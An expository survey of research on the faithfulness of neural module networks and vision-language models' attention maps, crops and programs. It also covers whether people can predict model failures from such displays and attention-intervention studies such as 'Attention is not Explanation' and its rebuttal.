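| | *find* selects | *filter* selects | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | All three dogs | The two black dogs | 2 |
| Merged | The two black dogs | The two black dogs | 2 |

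The count is the same, so training does not favor the first version. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes the general problem, which it calls a reasoning shortcut, in which a model gives accurate answers that obey the rules of the task but has learned the wrong concepts. One of its examples is a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A system that confused the two would still stop whenever it should, so its accuracy would not reveal the confusion.

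Other sentences can discourage merging. If the *find* module always returned only black dogs for "All the dogs are black", the counts of dogs and black dogs would match, and the network would output "true" even with a white dog in the picture. But the module's input depends on the whole sentence, so it can merge the two steps for one sentence and keep them apart for another. A few sentences that discourage merging may therefore not prevent it in others.

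A powerful counting module worsens the problem because it can produce the right number from bad inputs. The flexible version multiplies each box's visual features by the box's probability, adds up the results and feeds the sum to a small neural network, which outputs a count. If *find* gives every box about the same probability, the sum still describes the whole picture, and the small network can learn to count dogs from it. Because the answer is right, training doesn't correct *find*.

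### Simpler counting, extra training and hidden words

The most direct remedy is to take the visual features away from the counting module, so that it only adds up the probabilities. Training then raises the probabilities when the total is too low and lowers them when it is too high. To count correctly across many pictures, the network has to give high probabilities to roughly the right number of boxes, and the features of the dogs are the best available guide to which boxes to choose. This change raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.28 but lowered accuracy by 2.8 points.

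Adding up the boxes' probabilities can also give the wrong count. Twenty boxes at 5 percent each add up to 1, even if the picture contains no dog, and two boxes around the same dog count twice. The light counting module learns to discount overlapping and improbable boxes. It has fewer than 300 parameters and no access to the visual features, so it can't do the other modules' work. It matched the plain sum's F1 and recovered 1.2 points of accuracy.

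Another remedy is to train *find* and *filter* on correct boxes before the main training. Subramanian and colleagues took simple questions such as "Are there any red cars?" from GQA, a set of questions about photographs whose objects people had labeled. A proposed box counted as a positive example if its IoU with a labeled object was above 0.75 and as a negative one if below 0.25. This pretraining raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 without lowering accuracy, although the labels came from a different dataset than the test sentences.

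The third remedy let the network find the llamas. It erases the words that don't belong to a module before computing that module's input, so for "red car", *find* receives only "car". F1 rose to 0.33, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points, apparently because the extra context had been helping the network answer.

The two remedies together produced a gain of 0.19, more than the sum of their separate gains of 0.08 for pretraining and 0.05 for hiding words. A plausible explanation is that *find* learns little about cars in general from examples of red cars as long as its input shows that the sentence is about red ones.

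Even in the best network, scores varied by module and by object. The *find* module scored 0.52, while *relocate*, which moves from an object to a part or a neighbor of it, scored 0.21. The correct boxes for *relocate* cover only 7 percent of the image on average, compared with 19 percent for *find*, and they contain things like tongues and spots, which even people find hard to box. Scores were also low for rare objects. Subramanian and colleagues report averages of 0.71 for dogs, 0.29 for barbells, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. A user can put more trust in a map for "dogs" than in one for "safety pin" from the same module.

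### The same test on text

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the study with DROP, a set of questions about paragraphs that often require counting, sorting or arithmetic. Here each module spreads its weight over the words of the paragraph, with a total of 1. For 215 questions, they marked the stretches of text that each module should select and computed

$$I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j \in s_i} p_j$$

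where $s_1, \ldots, s_N$ are the correct stretches and $p_j$ is the weight on word $j$. Lower is better. A module with half its weight on the only correct stretch scores 0.69, using natural logarithms. The best possible score depends on the number of stretches. It is 0 for one, but 1.39 for two, since each can then have at most half the weight. The scores are therefore useful for comparing networks on the same questions but mean little on their own.

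| Network | Answer score (F1) | Faithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| *Trained without programs* | | |
| With a module that answers directly | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| Without that module | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| *Trained with some programs* | | |
| No extra supervision | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Supervised modules | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| Supervised, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |

The direct-answer module resembles the powerful counting module. It bypasses the other steps, which improves the answers, but the other modules then get less training and become less faithful.

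The last row shows what happens when an operation has no module of its own. To find the longest touchdown in a report on a football game, *find* should select every touchdown and a sorting module should pick the longest. Without the sorting module, *find* has to pick the longest touchdown itself, so its output no longer matches its name. In one of the paper's examples, such a network missed a two-yard touchdown run.

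Supervising the modules that find numbers and dates improved faithfulness without hurting the answers, as pretraining had done on photographs. It also improved modules that received no supervision, such as *find*, whose score fell from 13.7 to 7.6, where lower is better. The labels came from simple automatic rules, so this remedy may not need much human work.

### Faithful modules and new combinations

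One might expect faithful modules to handle new sentences better, because a *find* module that really finds dogs and a *filter* module that really filters for black should also work in longer or unfamiliar combinations.

On photographs, Subramanian and colleagues found no such benefit. They tested networks on programs that were longer than any in training, had more filters, or used filters and relations together for the first time. The least faithful network tended to do best. On text, they trained networks on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested them on questions about minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised the answer score in this test from 32.3 to 78.3.

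The text test suited faithful modules unusually well. A question about the shortest field goal needs the same list of field goals and distances as one about the longest, so a network that can produce the right list only has to handle a new last step. On photographs, even the best network had an F1 of 0.47, and a long program gives more chances for error. The unfaithful network could skip many of the program's steps because its counting module worked directly from the visual features. Faithful modules may help with new combinations only once they are accurate enough, but these experiments did not test that.

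### Why rendered scenes and photographs disagree

The precision of 0.98 on CLEVR and the F1 of 0.47 on photographs are not directly comparable, because the CLEVR measure only requires the center of a region to fall on an object, while the photograph measure requires a box to fit the object. But the difference in scoring can't explain the whole gap, since the best possible score on photographs was 0.89.

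Module reuse is probably a major cause. CLEVR has 15 words for shape, color, size and material, and its training set has 700,000 questions, so every filtering module appears in many different combinations. Subramanian and colleagues trained on 26,311 sentences with an open vocabulary. When only a handful of those sentences mention safety pins, training includes few examples where a shortcut fails.

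The designs also differ. In the network of Mascharka and colleagues, "cube" has its own module, which receives an image and a map but no text. If the question is about a red cube, the module gets that information only if the incoming map already marks red things. The *find* module for photographs handles every noun and receives information about the rest of the sentence unless those words are hidden.

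Objects in photographs are also harder to recognize. Guessing gives about 50 percent accuracy on true-or-false sentences, so a network with 71 percent accuracy must often fail to identify things, and its maps will be wrong in those cases even if each module does its intended job. But poor recognition can't explain why changing only the counting module raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.28 while accuracy fell.

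None of the three teams scored the same network on both kinds of image, so it is unknown how much each of these causes contributes. Good map scores on CLEVR are weak evidence about a network that works with photographs.

### Newer systems that write programs

The survey *Vision-Language Pre-training* (2022) reports that research on neural module networks had become less popular by 2022. More recent measurements are mostly of systems that write programs and models that crop images. VisProg's programs, for instance, call one model to locate objects and another to answer questions about the cropped images.

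These systems have the same shortage of correct intermediate answers. In *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained VisProg's vision models using only final answers, and accuracy on NLVR2 rose from 73.6 to 81.2 percent. They also checked 100 examples from each of three datasets by hand and found that most errors came from the vision models and very few from the programs.

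They did not score the located boxes, so the models could have learned shortcuts, as the module networks did. There is some indirect evidence against this. Models they trained inside VisProg on one dataset improved by 4.1 points on another, compared with 1.7 points for ordinary training without programs. A shortcut that depended on two modules having adapted to each other would be less likely to work on new questions.

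*Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) did check an intermediate step. It had models write programs to solve problems about diagrams of graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines, and compared the list of lines in each program with the true one. In one setup, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 506 programs, of which 101 gave wrong answers:

| What went wrong | Programs |
|---|---|
| Wrong graph, correct computation | 53 |
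| Correct graph, wrong computation | 9 |
| Both wrong | 13 |
| No explicit list to check | 26 |

The graph was wrong in 66 of the 75 failures that could be checked. In the two setups with published counts, only 11 of 296 correct programs and 1 of 128 came from wrong graphs, and some of those may be mistakes in extracting the list.

This gap is much smaller than in the module networks of 2020, and the design helps explain why. Ordinary code computes the answer from the list it has, and no later step can correct a wrong graph by using the diagram again. But the check is possible only when the program writes out its list, which 26 of the failed programs did not do.

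### Newer models that crop images

Some current vision-language models zoom in on part of an image before they answer. A crop is a cruder intermediate result than an attention map, but it makes the same kind of claim about where the relevant object is. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared the crops of seven such models with boxes that experts had drawn for 200 questions. Half of the questions ask about a visible detail, and the other half also require background knowledge or several steps of reasoning. The results for three of the models, in percent of questions, were:

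| Model and type of question | Right region, right answer | Right region, wrong answer | Wrong region, right answer | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, detail | 41 | 3 | 38 | 18 |
| DeepEyes, reasoning | 27 | 13 | 33 | 27 |
| Mini-o3, detail | 65 | 10 | 8 | 17 |
| Mini-o3, reasoning | 47 | 28 | 11 | 14 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, detail | 71 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, reasoning | 56 | 13 | 17 | 15 |

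DeepEyes zoomed in on every question, but about half of its correct answers came with a crop of the wrong region. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the share was about a tenth on questions about details and just under a quarter on reasoning questions. Models therefore still reach correct answers after wrong intermediate steps, although how often this happens varies a great deal between models.

The measure is lenient, so the true gap may be wider. Li and colleagues divide the overlap between the crop and the expert's box by the area of each, and a crop passes if either result exceeds 0.5. A crop of the entire image would pass because it always contains the whole expert box, even though it doesn't single out any object. However, these models also receive the full image, so a right answer after a wrong crop need not be a lucky guess.

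Locating the right region is associated with answering correctly. *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong answers tended to have boxes with a lower IoU. In *SIEVES*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) applied this link by training a small model to estimate how far to trust each answer. It judges whether the answer is correct, whether the crops contain the relevant region and whether the answer fits the crops. They included the third judgement because models sometimes cropped the right region and then gave an unrelated answer. At a fixed error rate, a system using the small model could answer up to six times as many questions as methods that did not use crops.

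### Correct regions that go unused

The scores for maps, masks and crops all compare an intermediate output with the right answer for that step, so a network with perfect maps would get a perfect score even if it didn't use them to produce its final answer.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, show that something like this happens in models that crop. They intercepted each model's first crop and replaced it either with one centered on the target or with a random one that did not contain it. They then checked whether the model's next statement correctly said if the target was there:

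| Model | Denied a visible target | Claimed to see an absent target |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% |

CodeV's developers had rewarded it for cropping the right region, and it would do well on a test of where it crops. But when given a correct crop, it usually answered that the target was absent. DeepEyes had the opposite problem and answered that the target was present in almost any picture.

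All three models zoomed in for more than 94 percent of questions, but zooming improved their accuracy by at most 3 points and sometimes reduced it. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the training of DeepEyes, its accuracy without zooming rose from 71.9 to 83.3 percent on one benchmark, while the rate at which it reported absent targets as present rose from 51.7 to 100 percent. They suspect that the training questions were too easy. If a model can answer from the full image, it gets the same reward whether or not it uses the crop. They then trained a model on questions for which a correct crop made a difference, and it was correct on 94.5 percent of the replaced crops.

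Results from harder questions fit this explanation. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of small targets in crowded scenes, GPT-5.4 answered only 14.3 percent of questions correctly without zooming, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.3 percent. When the experimenters replaced the requested crops with random regions that excluded the target, accuracy fell to 10.3 and 13.3 percent. With random regions that could include the target, it was 23.7 and 25.7 percent, so these models were using what the crops contained. They are also much stronger than the three models Zhao and colleagues examined, which may explain part of the difference.

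A model can also use the right object and still answer wrongly. Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Fail?*, erased the correct object from the internal features of a small vision-language model and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. On questions that mainly required selecting an object, the model depended on the correct object more when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. The pattern reversed on questions about relations between objects.

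## Whether people can predict failures from the maps

An accurate map is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusions from it. Researchers had often called module networks easier to understand, but Hu and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this with people, so they ran one in 2018. They compared Stack-NMN, their network that keeps its maps on a stack, with MAC, which answers the same CLEVR questions without distinct modules. MAC repeats one general-purpose unit for 12 steps and, like Stack-NMN, attends to both the words and the image at every step.

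### The Stack-NMN study

The study included two versions of Stack-NMN. One learned from examples of correct layouts, which specify the module to run at each step, and the other learned from answers alone. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, made two kinds of judgement:

- *Clarity.* Workers saw the image attention and the most attended words at each step, along with the network's answer. They rated how clear it was what the network was doing, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). They rated 200 examples from each network.
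- *Failure prediction.* Workers saw the steps without the answer and guessed whether the network had answered correctly. Each network contributed 100 successes and 100 failures, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Network | Clarity | Failure prediction | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, supervised layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN, no layout supervision | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
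| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

The margins are 95 percent confidence intervals, and their size corresponds to 200 guesses per network, of which workers got about 109, 125 and 113 right. Their accuracy was clearly above chance only for the version without layout supervision, where the interval runs from 55.8 to 69.2 percent, while the other two intervals include 50 percent.

Its lead of 6 points over MAC is uncertain. The margin of error for a difference between two independent percentages is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, here about 9.6 points, so the true difference could be anything from a deficit of 3.6 points to an advantage of 15.6. Its lead of 8 points over the supervised version is also uncertain, with a range from −1.6 to 17.6.

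Both versions of Stack-NMN received much higher clarity ratings than MAC. Some of the difference may be due to length, since Stack-NMN used fewer steps on average than MAC's 12. The displays for Stack-NMN also named the main module at each step, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the maps.

A more serious gap is that no group of workers saw only the image and the question. Some questions are visibly harder than others, so people might beat 50 percent without seeing the network's steps. The 62.5 percent result shows that workers could predict failures to some extent, but not that the maps helped them.

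Even if workers are this accurate, their predictions would be of little use in practice, because failures are much rarer there than in the study. Suppose that workers judge 62.5 percent of successes and 62.5 percent of failures correctly. The unsupervised version gets about 70 out of 1,000 ordinary questions wrong. The workers would flag 44 of those, along with 349 correct answers, so only about one in nine of their warnings would be correct.

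### Clear steps that may not be the real ones

Workers found the display from the version with supervised layouts clearest, but it had the lowest score for failure prediction. Hu and colleagues suspect that this version learned to imitate the layouts in its training data without necessarily using them to solve the problem. If so, a person would see a sensible sequence, such as finding the gray block and looking to its left, while the answer depended on something else. The unsupervised version had no layouts to imitate, so its choice of modules may have been more closely tied to getting the answer right.

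They did not test this explanation, and the 8-point difference could be due to chance. The networks also failed on different questions. The supervised version made half as many errors as the unsupervised one, and its remaining errors may have been harder to predict.

Later work on networks for referring expressions measured only clarity. In *Learning to Assemble Neural Module Tree Networks for Visual Grounding* (2018), six evaluators rated 60 examples from each of two models on the same four-point scale. The module network averaged 2.96, and a network that attends in several steps without a tree of modules averaged 2.28. *Joint Visual Grounding with Language Scene Graphs* (2019) reports that evaluators found about 73 percent of its model's examples clear or mostly clear, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model. These ratings measure plausibility, so they can't show whether an evaluator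 would notice that the model was about to choose the wrong object.

### Predicting answers to questions about photographs

Studies of other question-answering systems did include people who saw no maps. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) recruited 280 workers to predict the behaviour of a model that answers questions about photographs. Each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 images, the first 50 for training and the last 50 for testing.

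Workers without training feedback predicted whether the model was right with 62.7 percent accuracy, compared with 58.3 percent for always guessing that it was right. Workers who were told after each training example whether the model had been right did about 13 points better than those without feedback. In a harder task, where workers had to predict the model's exact answer, feedback raised accuracy from 21.3 to 51.1 percent.

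Attention maps and Grad-CAM heat maps made no statistically significant difference in either task, with or without feedback. The 280 workers were spread across many conditions, so the study could have missed a small benefit, but seeing 50 examples of what the model did clearly helped more than the maps. One worker, calling the model "she", commented that "looking at the right spot doesn't always mean she will guess correctly". When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

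The heat maps contained information useful for predicting failures. A small network given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted failures with 73.1 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for one given the question and ordinary image features. People apparently couldn't extract the same information by looking at the maps.

Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, offer an explanation for this. In their study, people who saw only the image and question predicted a model's success with 57.2 percent accuracy, and people who also saw its attention map reached 56.9 percent. Each figure comes from at least 3,000 judgements. (The first figure also suggests that 50 percent is too low a baseline for the Stack-NMN study, although the questions were different.)

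People expected a correct answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the image. To measure relevance, Ray and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each map and a record of where people had looked to answer the same question. The average correlation was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong, so relevance was almost useless for predicting whether the model was right. In one example, the question was what kind of truck the picture showed. The map highlighted the truck, which was a dump truck, but the model answered "pickup".

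They also trained maps to resemble human attention. Average relevance rose to 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones. Training a display to look sensible can make it look sensible even when the model fails, which is similar to the explanation Hu and colleagues proposed for supervised layouts. This is only an analogy, because here a separate network produced the maps and learned directly from human attention.

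To warn people about such cases, Ray and colleagues added error maps. They trained a second network to predict whether the first would fail, then used Grad-CAM to highlight the regions behind a prediction of failure. People who saw error maps together with improved attention maps reached 60.0 percent:

| Display | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and question only | 64.0% | 49.3% | 57.2% |
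| Attention map | 63.2% | 49.6% | 56.9% |
| Improved attention map and error map | 59.5% | 60.4% | 60.0% |

People recognized 11 percentage points more of the failures but 4.5 points fewer of the successes, so some of the gain came from predicting failure more often overall. The second network's predictions were about 70 percent accurate. A user would have done better to follow these predictions than to interpret the maps.

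A third study, *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020), found a clearer benefit. It divided 90 participants into six groups of 15. One group saw no explanations, and the other five saw different displays, including attention maps. Over 10,513 trials, the groups with explanations predicted the system's success more accurately, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the system was wrong.

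This result calls for caution because some displays combined the model's attention with object labels and descriptions written by people, which can be informative on their own. The chi-squared significance test also treated trials as independent even though each participant contributed many, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result.

People were also poor judges of which displays had helped them. When the system was wrong, participants who rated an explanation as more helpful made less accurate predictions. Participants who could redraw the attention map and see the new answer were more confident than the other groups given explanations, but less accurate on average.

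### Believing wrong predictions

Heat maps can also make a wrong prediction more convincing. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation for image classifiers in 19 studies with 50 participants each. Participants who saw a bird photograph with a Grad-CAM map for the model's prediction believed 72.4 percent of the correct predictions and 67.2 percent of the wrong ones. The experimenters hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the maps rather than their knowledge of birds.

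In a second task, participants saw four possible predictions, each with its own map, and had to choose the correct one. With Grad-CAM maps for bird images, they chose correctly 71.2 percent of the time when the model's own prediction was right and 26.4 percent when it was wrong. Guessing would have scored 25 percent, so the maps gave people almost no help in correcting the model's mistakes.

BagNet, one of the other methods, is especially relevant to module networks because its heat maps are part of its computation. It makes one map of evidence for each class, adds up the values in each map and predicts the class with the highest total. To identify the model's prediction, participants only had to pick the map with the most evidence. On birds, they picked correctly 50.4 percent of the time when the model was right and 30.0 percent when it was wrong. They often failed because the maps for the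 leading classes looked too similar. Even a faithful map, one that exactly determines the model's output, can therefore be hard for people to use.

Kim and colleagues found near-zero correlations between participants' confidence in a prediction and three automatic measures of how well the heat map located the object, including IoU. Scoring a map against the correct object, as researchers have done with module networks, therefore cannot replace testing it with users.

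### Warnings from outside the map

Attention in more recent models may contain little information that people could use to predict failures. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) tested measures of spatial attention in three families of vision-language models. Classifiers trained on these measures correctly predicted whether an answer was right only 52 to 55 percent of the time, near chance. A deeper classifier for one architecture reached an AUC of 0.725, but the model's hidden states and the consistency of its repeated answers were better predictors.

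Separate checks on an explanation can help more. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) studied written explanations for people who cannot see the image, such as blind users. In one example, a model's output states that a photograph was taken at noon and mentions a clock and the shadows, but the clock shows another time. The explanation sounds convincing to someone who can't check it.

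Each explanation received two scores. For the first, the vision-language model GPT-4o turned the explanation's visual claims into yes-or-no questions and answered them from the image. The second measured how well the explanation ruled out other answers. When participants saw the product of the two scores next to the explanation, their accuracy in judging the model's answers rose by 11.1 points, and the share of its wrong answers that they believed fell by 15.4 points. The study did not include attention maps, but the same approach might work for them, for instance with a second model that checks whether the highlighted object fits the phrase.

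### Finding a faulty module and trusting an answer

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps for image models, and the results depended heavily on what people were trying to do. Of the 47 studies with a comparison group that saw no maps, 55 percent found a benefit, 70 percent found no effect and 30 percent found harm in at least one condition or measure. (The categories overlap because one study can report several results.)

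Maps most consistently helped people find bugs and biases. Results were mixed when people had to predict whether a model was right, and maps rarely helped people classify images themselves. In one comparison in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, 2021), maps made teams of people and AI worse at identifying dog breeds than the AI alone.

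The difference makes sense because developers have more information than users. A developer tracing an error already knows that the answer is wrong and usually knows which object the phrase refers to. They can also compare many examples and test a suspicion by retraining, as Mascharka and colleagues did with the "cube" module that missed a cyan cube, so a false lead wastes time. A user usually has a single answer and must decide whether to believe it. If the network answers that there is no cyan cube, an empty map for "cyan cube" is consistent with both a correct answer and a missed cube.

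Müller found that maps helped people understand mistakes when a model relied on the wrong part of the image, such as the background, but not when it confused two similar classes, because it was then using the right part of the image. So maps should help developers more with wrong-object errors than with errors like the dump truck. But developers may also misread maps. In interviews, some stopped searching for other bugs after a few examples suggested one problem.

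A person who commands a robot is in some ways closer to the developer's position. Someone who can see the table and says "push the small blue cylinder" knows which cylinder they mean. If the robot displayed the phrase's map before moving, the person could compare it with the intended object and stop the robot if they didn't match. This comparison concerns location, which Müller considers the kind of information heat maps are best suited to provide.

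The studies of failure prediction covered answers and image labels, not actions, so they don't show how well such a display would work. A direct test would show one group of people a scene, a command and the maps, and ask them which object the robot will approach. A second group would make the same prediction without the maps. The test would need many cases where the robot approaches the wrong object, because otherwise people could do well by always naming the object the command describes.

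## Experiments that change the attention

Suppose two agents receive the command "push the small blue cylinder". Each agent's attention map puts nearly all its weight on the correct cylinder, and each agent pushes it. The first agent chooses its moves from the features in the highlighted cell. The second relies on a location in its memory, and its map has no effect on what it does. Their maps and actions are the same, so nobody could tell them apart by looking. But if an experimenter moves the weight to a red square and runs both agents again, the first goes to the square and the second still pushes the cylinder.

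Changing the attention is an intervention, and it can reveal a dependence that observation misses. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model under instructions not to use a particular word. When the model was strongly inclined to use the word, "Do not" received 0.6 percent of the attention whether or not the model obeyed. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message inserted into a model's context. Only one kind affected the model's behaviour, and it was not the kind that received the most attention.

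### Different weights with the same prediction

In 2019, three teams tested attention by changing it in networks that classify text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, used seven two-way classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether a hospital discharge summary indicates diabetes. They also used question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main network was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. Softmax attention gives each vector a weight, and a final layer makes the prediction from the weighted sum.

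"Attention is not Explanation" reports two experiments that changed only the attention weights and kept the word vectors and the final layer fixed. The first shuffled the weights among the words 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. The second searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. It measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights on entirely different words.

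For one negative review, the original map emphasized the word "waste". The search found a map that emphasized "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with either map. Shuffling the attention weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. On most tasks, many texts had alternative maps that differed from the original by close to the maximum of 0.69. The exception was diabetes: when the network predicted that a patient had the disease, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the summary were decisive.

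The arithmetic of such a classifier shows how this can happen. If $h_t$ is the vector for word $t$, $\alpha_t$ its weight and $\theta$ the final layer, the output is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\left(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\right) = \sigma\left(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\right), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The weights matter only through an average of the scores $s_t$. If three words have scores of −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7, the output is about 0.01 whichever word gets the weight. Scores can become this similar because the recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector. The vector for "was" may then be nearly as negative as the one for "waste".

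Jain and Wallace suspected this mixing, and results from a simpler network without it support their suspicion. They compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each word. The average Kendall's tau, a rank correlation with a maximum of 1, ranged across tasks and classes from 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent network and from 0.48 to 0.84 for a network that processes each word separately.

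### Removing the most heavily weighted items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested how much the original attention weights matter, which finding unusual weights with the same output doesn't show. They set individual weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the network's decision changed. The network predicted topics for Yahoo Answers and ratings for IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, with five or ten classes. Their standard network attends to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and they edited only the weights on the sentences.

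Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, so the weights had some meaning. In 8 to 12 percent of documents, depending on the dataset, removing the top sentence changed the decision and removing the random one did not. But in 84 to 90 percent, neither removal changed the decision, partly because documents can be redundant. For example, a question about sport may mention the sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

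Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the network's decision changed. If attention ranks items by importance, this should take few removals. Removing items in order of their gradients often took fewer. For every network that mixed context into its vectors, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

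The result again depended on how the network mixed the words. In networks that combined each word only with its near neighbors, decisions changed after far fewer removals than in recurrent ones. In networks with no mixing, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. These simpler networks had more readable attention but were 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones.

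### Whether the alternative weights are learnable and useful

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the part of the network that computes them. An average IMDb review has 179 words, and the classifier reduces their scores to a single number. Jain and Wallace also searched separately for each review, so many sets of weights gave the same result, as one would expect. No trained network had produced those weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter did not accept them as equally good explanations.

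In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the tasks needed attention by retraining the networks with equal weights on every word. On two news-classification tasks this made almost no difference, with F1 scores falling from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped these tasks, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also trained the same network eight times from different random starting points. The weights were similar each time on short movie-review sentences, but varied a good deal for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights less remarkable for those patients.

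Next they tested whether the learned weights were useful to another model. They built a simple classifier that processes each word separately and forced it to use weights from elsewhere. They also trained adversaries, networks that had to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. The F1 scores were:

| Task | Original network | Original, equal weights | Simple classifier, equal weights | Simple classifier, original's weights | Simple classifier, adversary's weights |
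|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Movie-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better on every task with the original weights than with weights it learned for itself. The adversary's weights were usually much worse. On IMDb reviews, the adversary scored 0.905, as good as the original, but the simple classifier scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter.

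Even so, adversaries existed for all four tasks. Some matched the original model's F1 score almost exactly, although their attention weights differed from the original's by an average of at least 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 0.69. Researchers can therefore train a model to display misleading attention while its predictions stay much the same.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the evidence on weak correlations convincing and confirmed that different weights can produce the same predictions. Their own tests show that attention is informative on average over a whole dataset. But an average is weak evidence about a single map from a single run, which is what someone needs to understand when investigating why an agent pushed the wrong object.

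### Tests on newer models

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how later researchers increasingly intervened on attention instead of only displaying it. This is harder in a transformer than in the classifiers of 2019, because each layer has several sets of attention weights, called heads, and information can also bypass them.

When an intervention doesn't change a model's behaviour, either the change in attention had no effect or the intervention barely moved the attention. To rule out the second explanation, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) confirms, in language models of up to 3.2 billion parameters, that 16 to 24 percent of the attention has moved before testing whether behaviour changes as predicted.

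What an experiment can show also depends on where it moves the attention. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) tests whether more attention to the image improves a vision-language model's answers. It adds a constant $\lambda$ to the scores of all image regions in the deep layers, before the softmax. This multiplies their weights relative to the text by $e^\lambda$, or about 2.7 if $\lambda$ is 1, but leaves the ratios between regions unchanged. If a layer gives a green cylinder twice as much attention as a blue one, it still does after the edit. Such a test can show whether the model uses the image too little, but not whether its attention determines which object it chooses. *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) makes a similarly broad edit by reducing the attention to a caption when the model answers.

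Other experiments change something besides the attention and test whether the maps change too. *STAR* (2026) altered the hidden states of a robot policy, and the attention on the task object stayed close to its original level.

### Which objections apply to module networks

Context mixing is partly a problem in the gSCAN network of Kuo and colleagues, because a cell's features also describe the cells around it. Moving the weight away from an object may therefore leave information about it in the input. The results of Serrano and Smith suggest training a version whose features describe one cell at a time. Its maps should be easier to interpret, though it may be less accurate.

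Redundancy is less of a problem for referring phrases than for sentiment classification. Several words in a review can each be a good reason to call it negative, so two different attention maps may both be reasonable explanations. But "the small blue cylinder" refers to only one object. If an experimenter moves all the attention weight to a red square and the agent still pushes the cylinder, the edited map is an incorrect explanation of the agent's action.

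The output is also harder to get right by accident. Many sets of attention weights can lead a review classifier to the same number, but a gSCAN agent has to produce a whole sequence of actions that ends with a particular object in a particular place. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted a similar contrast in the earlier results, where shuffling the weights changed predictions much more in question answering about news articles, the task with the most open-ended answers.

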